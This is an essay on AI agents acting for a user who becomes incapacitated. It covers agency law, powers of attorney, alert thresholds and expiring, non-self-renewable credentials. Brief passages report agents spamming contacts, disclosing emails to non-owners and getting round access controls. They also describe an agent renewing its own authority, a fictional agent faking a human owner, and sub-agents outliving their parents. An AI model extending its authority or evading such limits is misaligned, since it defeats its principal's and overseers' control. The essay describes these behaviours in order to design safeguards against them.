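A durable power of attorney is a legal grant of authority that survives the principal's loss of mental capacity. It can be written to take effect only when the principal becomes incapacitated, but then someone must certify the incapacity. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) drafted the main American model, the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), for US states to adopt. The act lets the principal name the person who certifies the incapacity, and that person may see the principal's health information and talk to the doctors to make that determination.

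If the principal named nobody to determine incapacity, or the person named cannot or will not act, the model act assigns the determination according to the cause. A physician or licensed psychologist certifies that the principal's ability to manage property or business affairs is impaired. A lawyer, a judge or an appropriate official certifies that the principal is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States. Michigan Legislature's *MCL 556 209*, one enacted version, requires the determination to be "in a record". This scheme covers more of the four conditions than the English one because it includes a healthy person detained abroad, but it has no certificate for a lost key.

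Certification gives a bank or an AI vendor something firm to rely on, and lawyers seem to want it. The model act's sponsors surveyed specialists and received 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. Over 70 percent agreed that a statute should provide for confirming that a power of attorney has taken effect. But certification takes time, because a relative has to learn of the illness, find the document, get a doctor to examine the principal and write down a finding, and then persuade the bank, which may still refuse. NCCUSL calls refusal to accept powers of attorney a "frequently reported problem", and the model act protects those who accept one in good faith and penalises many who refuse.

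Relatives can also disagree about a finding of incapacity, especially when capacity fluctuates and two doctors see the principal on different days. The model act avoids much of this by making a power of attorney effective on signing unless the document provides otherwise, so no one has to prove incapacity before the chosen person can help. The drawback is that this person can act while the principal is still well.

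Once a certificate marks an account as "incapacitated", software will keep that status until someone changes it. A certificate that an agent relies on should state which decisions it covers, when the examination took place and when someone will reassess the principal.

### False alarms and missed cases

Under the earlier assumptions, ten out of 100,000 users like Margaret are incapacitated. An alarm after five days of silence catches all ten, but also flags about 1,030 people who are fine. Waiting fifteen days reduces the false alarms to about ten, but leaves the ten people in hospital without help for another ten days. Neither rule detects people who still log in but whose judgement is impaired.

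No waiting time fixes this, but the system can match its response to the strength of the evidence. Let *p* be the chance that the principal is incapacitated, *L* the loss that a response would prevent if she is, and *C* the cost of the response if she isn't. The response is worth making when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that texting a neighbour does $5 of harm through embarrassment if Margaret is only away, and prevents $1,000 of harm if she is ill. The text is then worth sending once *p* passes about 0.5 percent. Holding payments to people she has never paid before might do $50 of harm if she is away and prevent $2,000 if she is ill, so it makes sense above about 2.4 percent. Handing her affairs to someone else might do $2,000 of harm and prevent $3,000, which requires *p* to be above 40 percent. After five silent days, with *p* at about 1 percent, the system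 should text the neighbour and do nothing more. If the neighbour reports that she is in hospital, the hold on new payees should begin at once and the handover can start. The system keeps paying her rent throughout.

By this reckoning, the researcher's agents began with too strong a response. On Margaret's figures, one silent night implies about a 1 in 2,000 chance of incapacity, which would not justify even the text to the neighbour. An agent may have other evidence, such as a message complaining of chest pain, and an immediate call can then be right, because *L* is far larger for a possible medical emergency than any sum in Margaret's account. Without such evidence, the number of alerts needs a limit. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes an agent with access to a software engineer's messages that bombarded him and his wife and also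 spammed random contacts. Contacts who have been spammed like this will probably ignore a real alert.

When the principal's judgement may be impaired, the system may do better to assess the payment than the person. While she is well, Margaret could decide that the system holds any large payment to a new recipient for 48 hours and tells her neighbour about it. The delay would apply whether or not her judgement was impaired, so nobody would have to assess her condition. But if she really did want to help a nephew in a hurry, he would have to wait two days for the money.

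Any step as serious as a handover should begin with a challenge period, a fixed time in which the principal can object before the change takes effect. The system should announce the change through several channels, including at least one that the person reporting the incapacity cannot access. This protects the principal from a false report, by a relative for example, provided that she is well enough to read the notice. It does little for a principal who is capable but out of contact, such as someone on a mountain, so the change also has to be easy to undo.

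An impaired principal can also object, and Margaret in the seventh week probably would. If any objection cancelled the process, it would fail the people who most needed it. But if the system ignored objections from anyone it suspected of impairment, it would be treating its suspicion as proof. A fair compromise is to pause the handover when she objects, and keep the hold on the disputed payment, until an independent person with no interest in where the money goes has spoken to her.

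How control is restored should depend on why it was restricted. If the system acted only on silence, a returning traveller should regain full control within minutes through one secure login, with the held payments listed for her to release or cancel. After a medical finding, a login is much weaker evidence that the principal has recovered. Lines logged back in to ChatGPT within days of nearly dying, while he was in hospital and by his own account vulnerable. Even after a medical finding, restoring control one matter at a time is better than waiting for a complete recovery that may never come. Margaret, for example, can regain control of her mail and household bills long before her portfolio.

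### The privacy cost

Better detection usually means watching the principal more closely. The service already has login times, and a check-in collects little more information. But to judge whether Margaret's behaviour has changed, a system has to study her spending, her letters and perhaps the way she writes, and then store a guess about her mental capacity. Her insurer and her landlord could both use that guess. If it is wrong, she may have trouble finding out that it exists.

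Closer monitoring can reveal things that nobody else sees. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a young woman who confided in a chatbot for months while her human therapist had no idea she was suicidal. Her mother learned of the conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages, only when a friend looked through her laptop months later. An alert to a person she trusted might have helped. But people may confide in software because they expect privacy, and some would stop if they knew it might call a relative.

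Reading everything doesn't guarantee timely help either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that was assigned to read through millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up. One former member felt that she read people's diaries for a living, yet in many cases the users who gave up their privacy got no help.

Login times and check-ins are easy to collect and work reasonably well for detecting absence and death. Reading private content mainly helps to detect impaired judgement, where the evidence is weakest and the intrusion greatest, so the system should do it only if the principal chose this while capable. She should also choose whom the system alerts and how much it tells them. Margaret's neighbour, for example, needs to know that she has been silent for five days but does not need to see her letters.

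## What the law does with an agent's authority on incapacity

In the common law, the judge-made law of England and the countries that inherited it, the traditional rule is that an agent's authority ends automatically when the principal permanently loses mental capacity, whether or not the agent knows. A human agent who had been paying Margaret's rent and managing her shares might therefore have lost the right to do so on the day of her stroke. Mukatis (1983), in *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, says this rule is frequently cited in the United States, but asks whether courts have made so many exceptions that they now state it without really following it.

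The usual reason for the rule is that an agent stands in for the principal and can do nothing that the principal could not lawfully do in person. If Margaret could not make a valid contract from her hospital bed, nobody could make one in her name. The other reason is control. Meiklejohn (1986), in *Incompetent Principals, Competent Third Parties, and the Law of Agency*, explains that agency depends on a principal who can understand the agent's acts and approve or reject them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote a comment in the *Restatement of Agency (Third)* that the principal must remain able to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and revoke the agent's authority, which is very close to noticing, overriding and revoking.

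This reasoning covers only mental incapacity. A healthy person detained abroad has no more practical control than a patient in a coma, but could still make a valid contract, so their agent's authority seems to survive. A separate rule in the American Law Institute's Restatement could still end that authority if circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A detained person's agent might therefore have to drop a risky investment plan and keep paying the mortgage. An organisation's agent loses authority when the organisation ceases to exist or starts winding up. That rule doesn't clearly apply to a blockchain organisation whose members have stopped voting.

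### Two English cases

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), the English Court of Appeal held a husband liable for boots and shoes that his wife had ordered on credit while he was insane, in the language of the time. Higgins explains in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions* that the husband had earlier led the trader to believe that his wife could buy on credit and that he would pay. After he entered a mental home, she ordered more goods without paying for them, and the trader sued him when he recovered.

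The three judges gave different reasons. Lord Justice Brett thought that the husband's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but that he should bear the loss because his earlier assurance had caused it. Lord Justice Bramwell thought that nothing short of dementia would have ended her authority. Lord Justice Cotton saw no need to decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband remained liable until the trader had notice of his illness.

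In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910) the same court held the agents personally liable. Toynbee had hired solicitors to defend him against a defamation claim, but became insane before the lawsuit began. Unaware of this, the solicitors accepted the court papers and filed a defence. They told the other side when they found out. The court ordered them to pay the plaintiff's costs because, by acting for Toynbee, they had implicitly promised that they had his authority. They were liable for breaking that promise even though they had believed they had his authority.

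In both cases the outsider, unaware of the illness, recovered the money, but from different people. Counsel in *Yonge* cited *Drew*, but the judges who held that the solicitors' authority had ended did not discuss it. Higgins blames the confusion on judges who failed to separate an agent's authority from the agent's power to bind the principal. Suppose a collector tells an auctioneer that a friend will bid for a table on the collector's behalf, then withdraws the friend's instructions but forgets to tell the auctioneer. If the friend buys the table anyway, he has no authority, but the collector must still pay. Higgins reads *Drew* to mean that an agent whom the principal has presented to a trader keeps the power to bind the principal until the trader learns of the principal's insanity.

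*McLaughlin v Daily Telegraph* (1904) bears on Margaret's share sale. A wife had sold her husband's shares under a void power of attorney. After he recovered, the High Court of Australia ordered the companies to put him back on their registers. Chief Justice Griffith thought the companies could recover their loss from the wife, and that she could recover from her husband as much as he had gained from the sale. If someone without authority sold Margaret's shares to pay her rent, she would have gained a good deal from the sale.

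Both English cases remain in use. CLIC's *Agency*, a guide to Hong Kong law, relies on *Yonge* for the rule that incapacity automatically revokes an ordinary agent's authority, and on *Drew* for the rule that the principal may still be liable to an outsider who did not know of the incapacity. In England, Hill's *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* (2026) reports that the High Court cited *Yonge* in *Van Minh v Da Guang Tankers* (2026) on solicitors' implied promise that they have authority, a point that does not depend on anybody's mental state.

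### Temporary incapacity and notice in the United States

Applied strictly, the rule would end an agent's authority whenever the principal had a general anaesthetic. The first Restatement avoided this with an illustration in which eight hours of insanity left the agency intact. Mukatis suggests that the drafters may have chosen eight hours with a sleeping principal in mind, and complains that they gave no guidance about incapacity lasting a day, a week or a month.

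The second Restatement, of 1958, was harsher and gave the principal's incapacity the same effect on the agent's authority as death, for as long as the incapacity lasted. *Diminished Client Capacity*, a guide for American lawyers, explains that this ended both actual authority and apparent authority, the authority an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's words or conduct. Both ended even if neither the agent nor the outsider knew of the incapacity.

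Section 3.08 of the third Restatement, published in 2006, largely abandons that approach. The principal's loss of capacity "to do an act" ends the agent's authority to do that act, so an agent can lose authority to trade shares but keep authority to pay the electricity bill. The authority ends only when the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal to lack capacity. For an outsider who deals with the agent, the termination takes effect only when the outsider has such notice. Apparent authority can last longer, until an outsider can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority.

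In a state whose courts follow section 3.08, a human agent who knew that Margaret was unconscious, but not whether she would recover, would keep his authority for all six weeks. Courts may depart from the Restatement, however, because it is not legislation. Section 3.08 is also hard to reconcile with section 3.04, under which a person can act as principal only if she would have capacity when the agent acts. Margaret would not meet that condition while unconscious. Section 3.08 presumably prevails because it is the more specific rule, but its wording does not settle the point.

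Meiklejohn describes a federal case that closely resembles Margaret's, *Campbell v United States*, which the Court of Claims decided in 1981. Lionel Campbell had given his son a general power of attorney in 1965, when he was healthy. On 9 December 1976 he had a cerebral haemorrhage and became incompetent. The next day his son used his father's money to buy a "flower bond" with a face value of $200,000, for about $155,000 by Meiklejohn's estimate. Such bonds paid little interest, but the government accepted them at face value in payment of estate tax after the owner died. Campbell died on 2 January 1977. The government refused to accept the bond at face value, arguing that the power of attorney had ended with the haemorrhage and that Campbell had never owned the bond.

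The court decided for the estate, which probably saved about $20,000. It held that if nobody had declared the principal incompetent, and the condition might be reversible, a purchase by an existing agent was voidable, not void. The purchase therefore stood unless Campbell or his successors cancelled it, and the government had no right to cancel it. The son knew his father was ill, so knowledge of the incapacity did not by itself end his authority. The court did not say what it would have decided if the son had waited "a substantial time", long enough for a court to appoint a guardian, so it is unclear whether three weeks would be too long.

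Courts have been less generous when asked in advance whether an agent could carry on. In *Capital National Bank v Stoll* (1934), an 87-year-old man had given his son authority to run his business until the final distribution of his estate, and then became incompetent. The California Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the son from interfering with the property. Meiklejohn cites two Pennsylvania cases with similar results. There are only a few cases, but the difference makes sense, because a court reviewing a past purchase can see whether it turned out well, while a court asked in advance has to decide whether to leave an unsupervised person in charge.

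Meiklejohn also objects that the rule in *Campbell* is one-sided. The incapacitated person can keep a good bargain and cancel a bad one, while an honest seller who did not know of the incapacity must accept either choice. But cancelling every transaction would often hurt the person the law means to protect. Meiklejohn cites a study by Virtue of about 830 American cases in which a contract was challenged for mental infirmity. In at least half of the contracts that the courts enforced, enforcement protected the impaired person's interests, or that person had no real stake in the result.

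### Powers of attorney that survive

Legislatures dealt with the problem by allowing durable powers of attorney, which let people arrange in advance for an agent's authority to continue after they lose capacity. Nearly every American state allowed them by the mid-1980s. Many people regarded the alternative, a court-appointed guardian, as humiliating, expensive and cumbersome. The drafters of the Uniform Probate Code, an earlier model statute, described durable powers as "a form of senility insurance" for people who could not afford to set up a trust.

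Under that code, a power of attorney was durable only if the document said so. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act of 2006 reversed the default, so in states that adopt it, a power is durable unless the document says that incapacity ends it. People can still use the "springing" powers mentioned earlier, which take effect only on incapacity.

In the Maine Legislature's version of the act, *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* ends a power when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is accomplished, or when the document provides. The principal's incapacity ends it only if it is not durable. Even then, an agent who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the incapacity still binds the principal. The same rule protects an outsider who relies on the power in good faith and without that knowledge. The Michigan Legislature has enacted parallel wording. Actual knowledge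 is harder to prove than notice, which under the Restatement can include facts that a person had reason to know. In Maine, the agent's authority also does not lapse with time unless the document sets an end date.

Florida has an important exception. The Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023) suspends the agent's authority once anyone starts court proceedings to determine the principal's incapacity. This can stop a dishonest agent before the judge has heard any evidence, but it also means that a relative who distrusts an honest agent can stop him from paying the rent by filing a petition.

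In England and Wales, a lasting power of attorney under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 survives the principal's loss of capacity, but the Office of the Public Guardian must register it before anyone can use it. Hong Kong has similar "enduring" powers. Some other powers survive incapacity because they protect the person who holds them. In Hong Kong, for example, a lender may hold an irrevocable power over a borrower's property as security for a debt, and the power lasts until the borrower has repaid.

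None of these instruments can make Margaret's AI agent her attorney. The English act requires an attorney to be an adult or, for property and financial affairs only, a trust corporation. The American model act requires a "person", a term that includes companies but not software. Margaret could give a durable power to a friend, who could then use the AI agent as a tool. Clicking "allow" in an app would not create a durable power. Meiklejohn argues that the law should enforce the appointment of an agent whom nobody can supervise only if it was made with standard formalities, because these make people stop and think and leave reliable evidence of what they chose. A permissions screen provides the evidence, but people tired of prompts may click through it without thinking.

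### Authority in an emergency

An agent who cannot reach the principal sometimes gains authority. Under the English doctrine of agency of necessity, a person in charge of someone else's property may take urgent steps that the owner never authorised, if the person cannot practically get instructions and acts reasonably and in good faith. English courts have kept the doctrine narrow. In *Prager v Blatspiel* (1924), London dealers were holding furs for a Romanian buyer when the German occupation of Romania cut off contact with him. They sold the furs and later claimed to have acted as his agents of necessity. The court rejected the claim because furs keep well in storage and the dealers had not acted in good faith.

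On this reasoning, a human agent in England would have a fair argument for renewing Margaret's insurance on its last day, but a weak one for selling her shares because the market looked bad. The argument for taking the new lease falls between the two. Margaret could lose her home if the landlord's deadline passed, but the agent might have been able to ask for more time.

In the United States, "agency by necessity" often means something narrower. Meiklejohn describes it as a doctrine that makes an incompetent person pay for necessaries that someone else buys for them, meaning whatever they reasonably need for support, maintenance and comfort. Some scholars see this not as real agency but as an obligation that the law imposes for the supplier's sake. English law similarly requires a person who lacks capacity to pay a reasonable price for necessary goods and services. A grocer who delivered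 food to Margaret's flat could probably recover its value in either country, whether a person or an AI agent had placed the order, but might recover less than the full bill if the price was inflated.

### Whether these rules apply to AI agents

Kolt points out that the Restatement's drafters said only that computer programs cannot be legal agents "at present", and cited a single article in support. Scherer argues that agency law suits AI because it already allows for agents who use discretion and sometimes defy instructions. Chesterman replies that principals are not liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority, so the doctrine fails where AI systems are hardest to control. Kolt takes neither side and does not ask how a court would apply agency law to AI.

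Incapacity makes Chesterman's objection stronger. Suppose a court treated Margaret's AI agent as a legal agent and held that her stroke had ended its authority. Margaret might then owe nothing, and the landlord would look for an agent to sue, as the plaintiff did in *Yonge*, but the agent would be a program with no money.

Desai and Riedl also oppose applying agency law directly, because software cannot consent and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it. They instead use agency law to identify harms that engineering should prevent. Much of their solution relies on APIs, the interfaces through which one program asks another for data or action. An AI agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts the request, so the seller can set conditions. In principle, a bank could refuse an incapacitated customer's agent in the same way, but someone would first have to tell the bank about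 the incapacity.

Riedl and Desai's earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), identifies a problem of loyalty. A shopping agent might find an item at $425 but buy it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did that would breach a legal duty. A healthy user might compare prices now and then, but nobody would do so for Margaret while she was in hospital.

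*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) argues that comparing AI agents to legal agents misleads people. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but a model's trainer, its host, an app developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. The user cannot see or change most of the others' choices. Calling the system an "agent" may lead users to expect loyalty, care and honest reporting that it cannot reliably provide. The paper cites a study in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described a request as urgent. The supposed nephew could also call his request urgent.

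This criticism seems right about duties and remedies, but agency law can still help decide what Margaret's landlord may rely on. That depends on what the landlord could see, regardless of who or what was emailing him.

The third Restatement uses notice to decide when incapacity ends an agent's authority, and that rule is harder to apply to software. Suppose the hospital emails Margaret's account to say that her brain damage is permanent, and her AI agent files the message. Kolt finds it unclear how to determine what an AI agent "knows" or "should know". The law often treats an agent's knowledge as the principal's, which here would mean that Margaret had notice of her own coma. Her vendor's staff can receive a letter, but they may never see her email. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which discusses Australian law, proposes a register of AI agents, arguing that the law can end an agent's authority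 only if the agent is a registered legal object. A register would give relatives and courts somewhere to send notice, but the proposal is not law.

### A contract in week three

Suppose in the third week Margaret's AI agent accepts the landlord's new one-year lease at $1,650 a month, when it should have set the letter aside. The landlord has received emails from her account for months and doesn't know about the stroke. In the seventh week Margaret comes home, finds she can no longer manage the stairs, and wants to leave. She could owe up to $19,800, less any rent the landlord can get by letting the flat to someone else.

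The table shows who would probably bear the loss if a human agent had signed, and what might happen with an AI agent.

| Who signed, and where | Main rule | Who probably bears the loss | How settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agent in England, whom Margaret had presented to the landlord as her representative | *Drew v Nunn* | Margaret | The result is old law; the judges disagreed about the reasons |
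| Human agent in England, whom she had not presented in that way | *Yonge v Toynbee* | The agent | Still cited, but hard to reconcile with *Drew* |
| Human agent in a US state that follows the third Restatement | Section 3.08 | Margaret, if the landlord reasonably believed the agent could sign | Clear on incapacity; apparent authority depends on the facts |
| Human agent in Maine, with a written power that covers leases and no actual knowledge of the stroke | State statute | Margaret | Settled by statute |
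| AI agent in any of these places | No rule directly on point | Probably Margaret at first | Inference |

The inference in the last row starts from laws on automated contracts. Under section 15C of Australia's Electronic Transactions Act 1999, a contract made by an automated system is not invalid solely because no person reviewed each step. Nearly every American state has a comparable rule. These laws prevent the lease from being invalid solely for lack of human review, but it could still be challenged because of Margaret's incapacity.

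A court that treats the AI agent as Margaret's instrument may regard the acceptance as her own act. An English court would then probably apply *Imperial Loan Co v Stone* (1892), which lets a person who lacked capacity escape a contract only by proving that the other side knew of the incapacity. This landlord didn't know, so Margaret would have to honour the lease. An American court that extended *Campbell* to software might let her cancel, unless it thought three weeks was too long. In either country, her lawyer could also argue that an unconscious person makes no decision, and that a program exceeding its instructions cannot make one for her. If that argument succeeded, the landlord would bear the loss.

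Courts have held businesses responsible for their software. Desai and Riedl cite Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a fare. But Air Canada ran the chatbot for its own business and could have corrected it at any time. Margaret is a consumer who was unconscious when her agent made the mistake. She could try to recover her loss from the vendor, but according to Desai and Riedl, the vendor's terms of service will probably disclaim any promise that the agent will work perfectly.

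In *Yonge*, honest solicitors had to pay because they had vouched for their own authority. No one has clearly vouched for an AI agent's authority in the same way. A legislature could make the vendor responsible for it, since the vendor can insure against such losses and can check more easily than a landlord whether a customer is still there. Vendors would then have a financial reason to notice when a customer stopped responding, but they would probably raise their prices or refuse to let agents sign contracts.

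The landlord's knowledge matters in almost every version of the case. If a neighbour had told him in the second week that Margaret was unconscious, he would have found it much harder to claim that he reasonably relied on an email from her account. Someone she had chosen could therefore protect her from contracts she never saw by sending a short message to the few people who regularly do business with her, though the message would also reveal that her flat was empty.

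## Time limits and the need to renew authority

Warning Margaret's landlord or revoking her agent's credentials works only if somebody knows about her stroke and thinks to act. Expiring authority avoids this problem because it ends at a set time unless someone entitled to renew it does so. If Margaret had to renew her agent's authority every two weeks, it would have run out while she was in hospital without anyone having to act.

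Website security offers good evidence that expiry is more dependable than revocation, even when the people responsible for revoking are able to act. A web certificate is a small file that lets a browser confirm that it has reached the real site. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), certificate issuers and browser makers voted to shorten the life of certificates. One reason given in the ballot is that issuers do not consistently revoke certificates within 24 hours when industry rules require it, even when they know exactly which ones the rule covers. Another is that a browser can check an expiry date on its own, but to learn of a revocation it must contact a service that lists revoked certificates, which may be slow or unavailable.

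### From issue to lapse

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a dated credential for agents that handle money on a blockchain. Such a credential could work for Margaret as follows.

1. Margaret signs a credential that names her, the agent, one permission, a start time and an end time.
2. Each time the agent tries to pay someone, a software wallet checks that she owns the agent, that a credential covers the payment, that the time falls between the two dates, and that nobody has revoked the credential.
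3. Before the end date, Margaret signs a new credential with a later one.
4. If she doesn't, the wallet refuses every payment after the end date.

Ramil and colleagues prove that their wallet never sends a payment after the end date if fewer than a third of the computers maintaining the ledger are faulty. The proof covers only actions that pass through the wallet. The agent could still email the landlord after that date unless the mail service made a similar check.

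The service that accepts the credential should check the expiry date itself, because an agent with a slow clock could keep acting after the credential expires. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) identified this clock problem when it proposed time-limited rights for computers that share files over an unreliable network. In its example, a workstation fetches a program from a file server and receives a ten-second lease on it. Five seconds later, the workstation can use its own copy without asking, because the server may not change the file during the lease without the workstation's approval. After ten seconds, the workstation has to check with the server again. If the workstation crashes, the server doesn't need to find out why it stopped responding and can change the file once the lease runs out.

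A lease that never ended could let one dead machine block a change permanently, while a lease of zero length would make the workstation check every time. Gray and Cheriton estimated from a working system's data that a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of the zero-length level and left the server's total traffic only 4.5 percent higher than with endless leases. Such short leases were practical partly because a machine can renew one in milliseconds, whereas each renewal would take some of Margaret's time and attention.

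### The shrinking life of web certificates

The certificate ballot passed in April 2025 with 29 votes in favour, none against and five abstentions. *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the full timetable, and DigiCert's *Shortened TLS/SSL Certificate Validity* confirms that the first cut in maximum certificate lifetime took effect in March 2026. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit issuer, is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require, and its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) announces the next cut.

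| From | Longest life the industry allows | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

One argument in the ballot is that a certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and that this record becomes less reliable over time. The argument also applies to delegation, because Margaret's signature shows what she wanted, and was able to decide, on the day she signed.

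Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says the organisation originally chose 90-day certificates because they were short enough to push site owners towards automatic renewal but long enough to renew by hand. AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days* quotes TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained from the vote on shorter lifetimes, warning that the change might lead sites without automatic renewal to give up encrypted connections. People who find it tiresome to renew an agent's authority could similarly choose the longest limit their AI vendor offers.

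### Choosing the length

Let *L* be the limit in days, *c* the cost of each renewal, *r* the chance per day that the principal becomes incapacitated, and *h* the expected harm from each day that the agent then runs unsupervised. Renewals cost *c*/*L* per day. Incapacity can begin at any moment between two renewals, so it leaves the agent with *L*/2 days of authority on average and *L* at most. The expected harm is therefore *rhL*/2 per day, and the total cost per day is

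*c*/*L* + *rhL*/2.

A longer limit lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −*c*/*L*² + *rh*/2, equals zero, so the best limit is

*L* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

If each renewal takes $0.50 worth of Margaret's attention, her risk of incapacity is 1 percent a year, and an unsupervised day does $200 of expected harm, the best time limit is about 13.5 days. The table uses the same assumed figures to compare this limit with others.

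| Limit | Average authority left at incapacity | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | $184 |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | $33 |
| 13.5 days | 6.8 days | $27 |
| 30 days | 15 days | $36 |
| 90 days | 45 days | $92 |

Nobody has good figures for *h*, but the time limit doesn't need to be precise, because doubling or halving the best limit raises the total cost by only a quarter.

Engineers reached the same formula by studying equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a hospital's standby generator. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, asks how often to check such a unit. If each check costs *c*₁, undetected failure costs *c*₂ per unit of time, and failures occur at a constant rate λ, the best interval *T* satisfies

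*e*^(λ*T*) − (1 + λ*T*) = λ*c*₁/*c*₂.

When failures are rare, *T* is very close to √(2*c*₁/(λ*c*₂)), which is the formula above with different letters. With Margaret's figures, the exact and approximate answers differ by about a minute. The chapter notes that the formula has the same form as a classic rule for how often a business should reorder stock.

The engineering results also show that the frequency of checks should rise in proportion to the square root of the failure rate. If Margaret's annual risk rose from 1 percent to 4 percent, her best limit would therefore halve, to a little under seven days.

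### When a healthy principal forgets

A capable principal will sometimes miss a renewal, because she is on holiday or ignores the reminder. If this happens with probability *a* at each renewal and costs *K* each time, the average cost of a renewal rises from *c* to *c* + *aK*, and the best limit becomes

*L* = √(2(*c* + *aK*)/(*rh*)).

If Margaret misses 2 percent of renewals, and each accidental lapse costs her $100 in late fees and trouble, the expected cost of each renewal rises from $0.50 to $2.50. Her best time limit then rises to about 30 days, and her total cost rises to about $60 a year.

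Reminding Margaret earlier helps because it gives her time to fix a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt, for example, advises site owners to renew after about two-thirds of a certificate's life. But renewing early also gives an incapacitated principal's agent more time to act alone. If Margaret always renewed at the two-thirds point, and each new term ran from that day, her agent would have between a third of *L* and the whole of *L* left when she fell ill, or two-thirds on average instead of half. If the margin cut missed renewals from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, the best limit would be about 17 days, with renewal after 11. The total cost would fall to about $45 a year, which would make the extra exposure worth accepting.

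Expiry works much less well when the principal's judgement is impaired, because she can still renew the agent's authority. Suppose that each renewal has a one-in-five chance of exposing the impairment, perhaps because it asks a question that she sometimes fails. The agent would then keep its authority for an average of 4.5 times *L* after the impairment began, or about 61 days with a 13.5-day limit. Shortening the limit to 4.5 days, the best value under this assumption, would reduce that to about 20 days. Both figures are optimistic because they treat each renewal as an independent test, and somebody who passes an easy question once will probably pass it again.

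### Renewals that prove nothing

Certificates can have short lives because software renews them automatically. An AI agent's authority shouldn't be renewed automatically, because the principal's failure to renew it is the evidence that something may be wrong. Gray and Cheriton noticed a milder form of this problem: a computer that renews its leases ahead of time keeps renewing them even when nobody is using the files.

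Automatic renewal suits website certificates because the issuer still tests the fact being certified, which is control of the web address. Let's Encrypt will soon cut the time it can reuse an earlier test from 30 days to 10, and from 2028 to seven hours. A dead person's website can properly pass that test because the certificate is not evidence of the owner's health. But if software renewed Margaret's agent only because the old credential was about to expire, it would do so without checking anything about Margaret.

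The agent might also renew its own authority. Margaret's agent reads her mail, so if the vendor emails her a renewal link, the agent can follow it. It could do this without intending to escape control. Some of the agents that Jha and colleagues tested got round access controls after ordinary errors, and an agent might treat an expiring credential as another error to fix. Hu and Fangting describe a more elaborate version, set in a fictional future where a rule requires every blockchain agent to have a human owner. An agent buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people to pass the biometric checks, and registers a human owner who doesn't exist, so its paperwork is in order.

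*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a specification for tracking whether agents are still running, counts any message that an agent sends as a sign that it is alive, but not messages that other components send about it. A similar rule would also suit the renewal of authority, where only the principal's own acts would count, never the agent's report that she is fine. The key she uses to sign renewals should therefore be kept on a device that the agent cannot use.

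It also matters who can restart a lapsed agent. In Hu and Fangting's account, a blockchain agent that runs out of money freezes, but anyone who sends it funds can revive it, even decades later. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) proposes a speculative design in which an agent goes dormant if its operator disappears, and a bounty is paid to anyone who proves possession of its memories and revives it. This kind of revival may be useful for an agent whose owner wanted it to outlive them, but it would let a stranger undo the time limit on Margaret's agent. Only she, or someone she has chosen, should be able to renew its authority.

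### Agents that outlive their parents

An agent may start other agents to handle parts of a task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that when the first agent stops, its sub-agents may keep running with nobody in charge. They recommend that stopping an agent should also stop every agent below it, and that each agent should have a limited lifespan in case the order to stop never arrives.

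*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, stops an agent and all its sub-agents in order, starting with the most deeply nested, so that no parent stops before its children. But somebody still has to retire the first agent, which an unconscious principal cannot do. A sub-agent with a limited lifespan stops without an order, provided that it cannot extend that lifespan itself.

The dates also have to match. If Margaret's agent had three days of authority left and could give a sub-agent a 30-day credential, the sub-agent would outlast it by nearly four weeks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) prevents this by giving each permission its own end date and requiring that

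*τ*(child) ≤ *τ*(parent),

where *τ* is the time after which a permission disappears. A parent can give its child less time than it has, but never more. The rule covers only permissions that pass through the system, so it would not catch a sub-agent that opened a new account elsewhere with its own password.

### Unfinished tasks and lasting promises

A time limit can fall between two steps of a task. If Margaret's agent has cancelled her old insurance policy but has not yet bought the new one when its authority ends, she has no cover. Stopping the agent then is worse than stopping it before the cancellation or after the purchase. *L3M* can restore files that an agent changed on its own machine, but it cannot take back a web request the agent has already sent.

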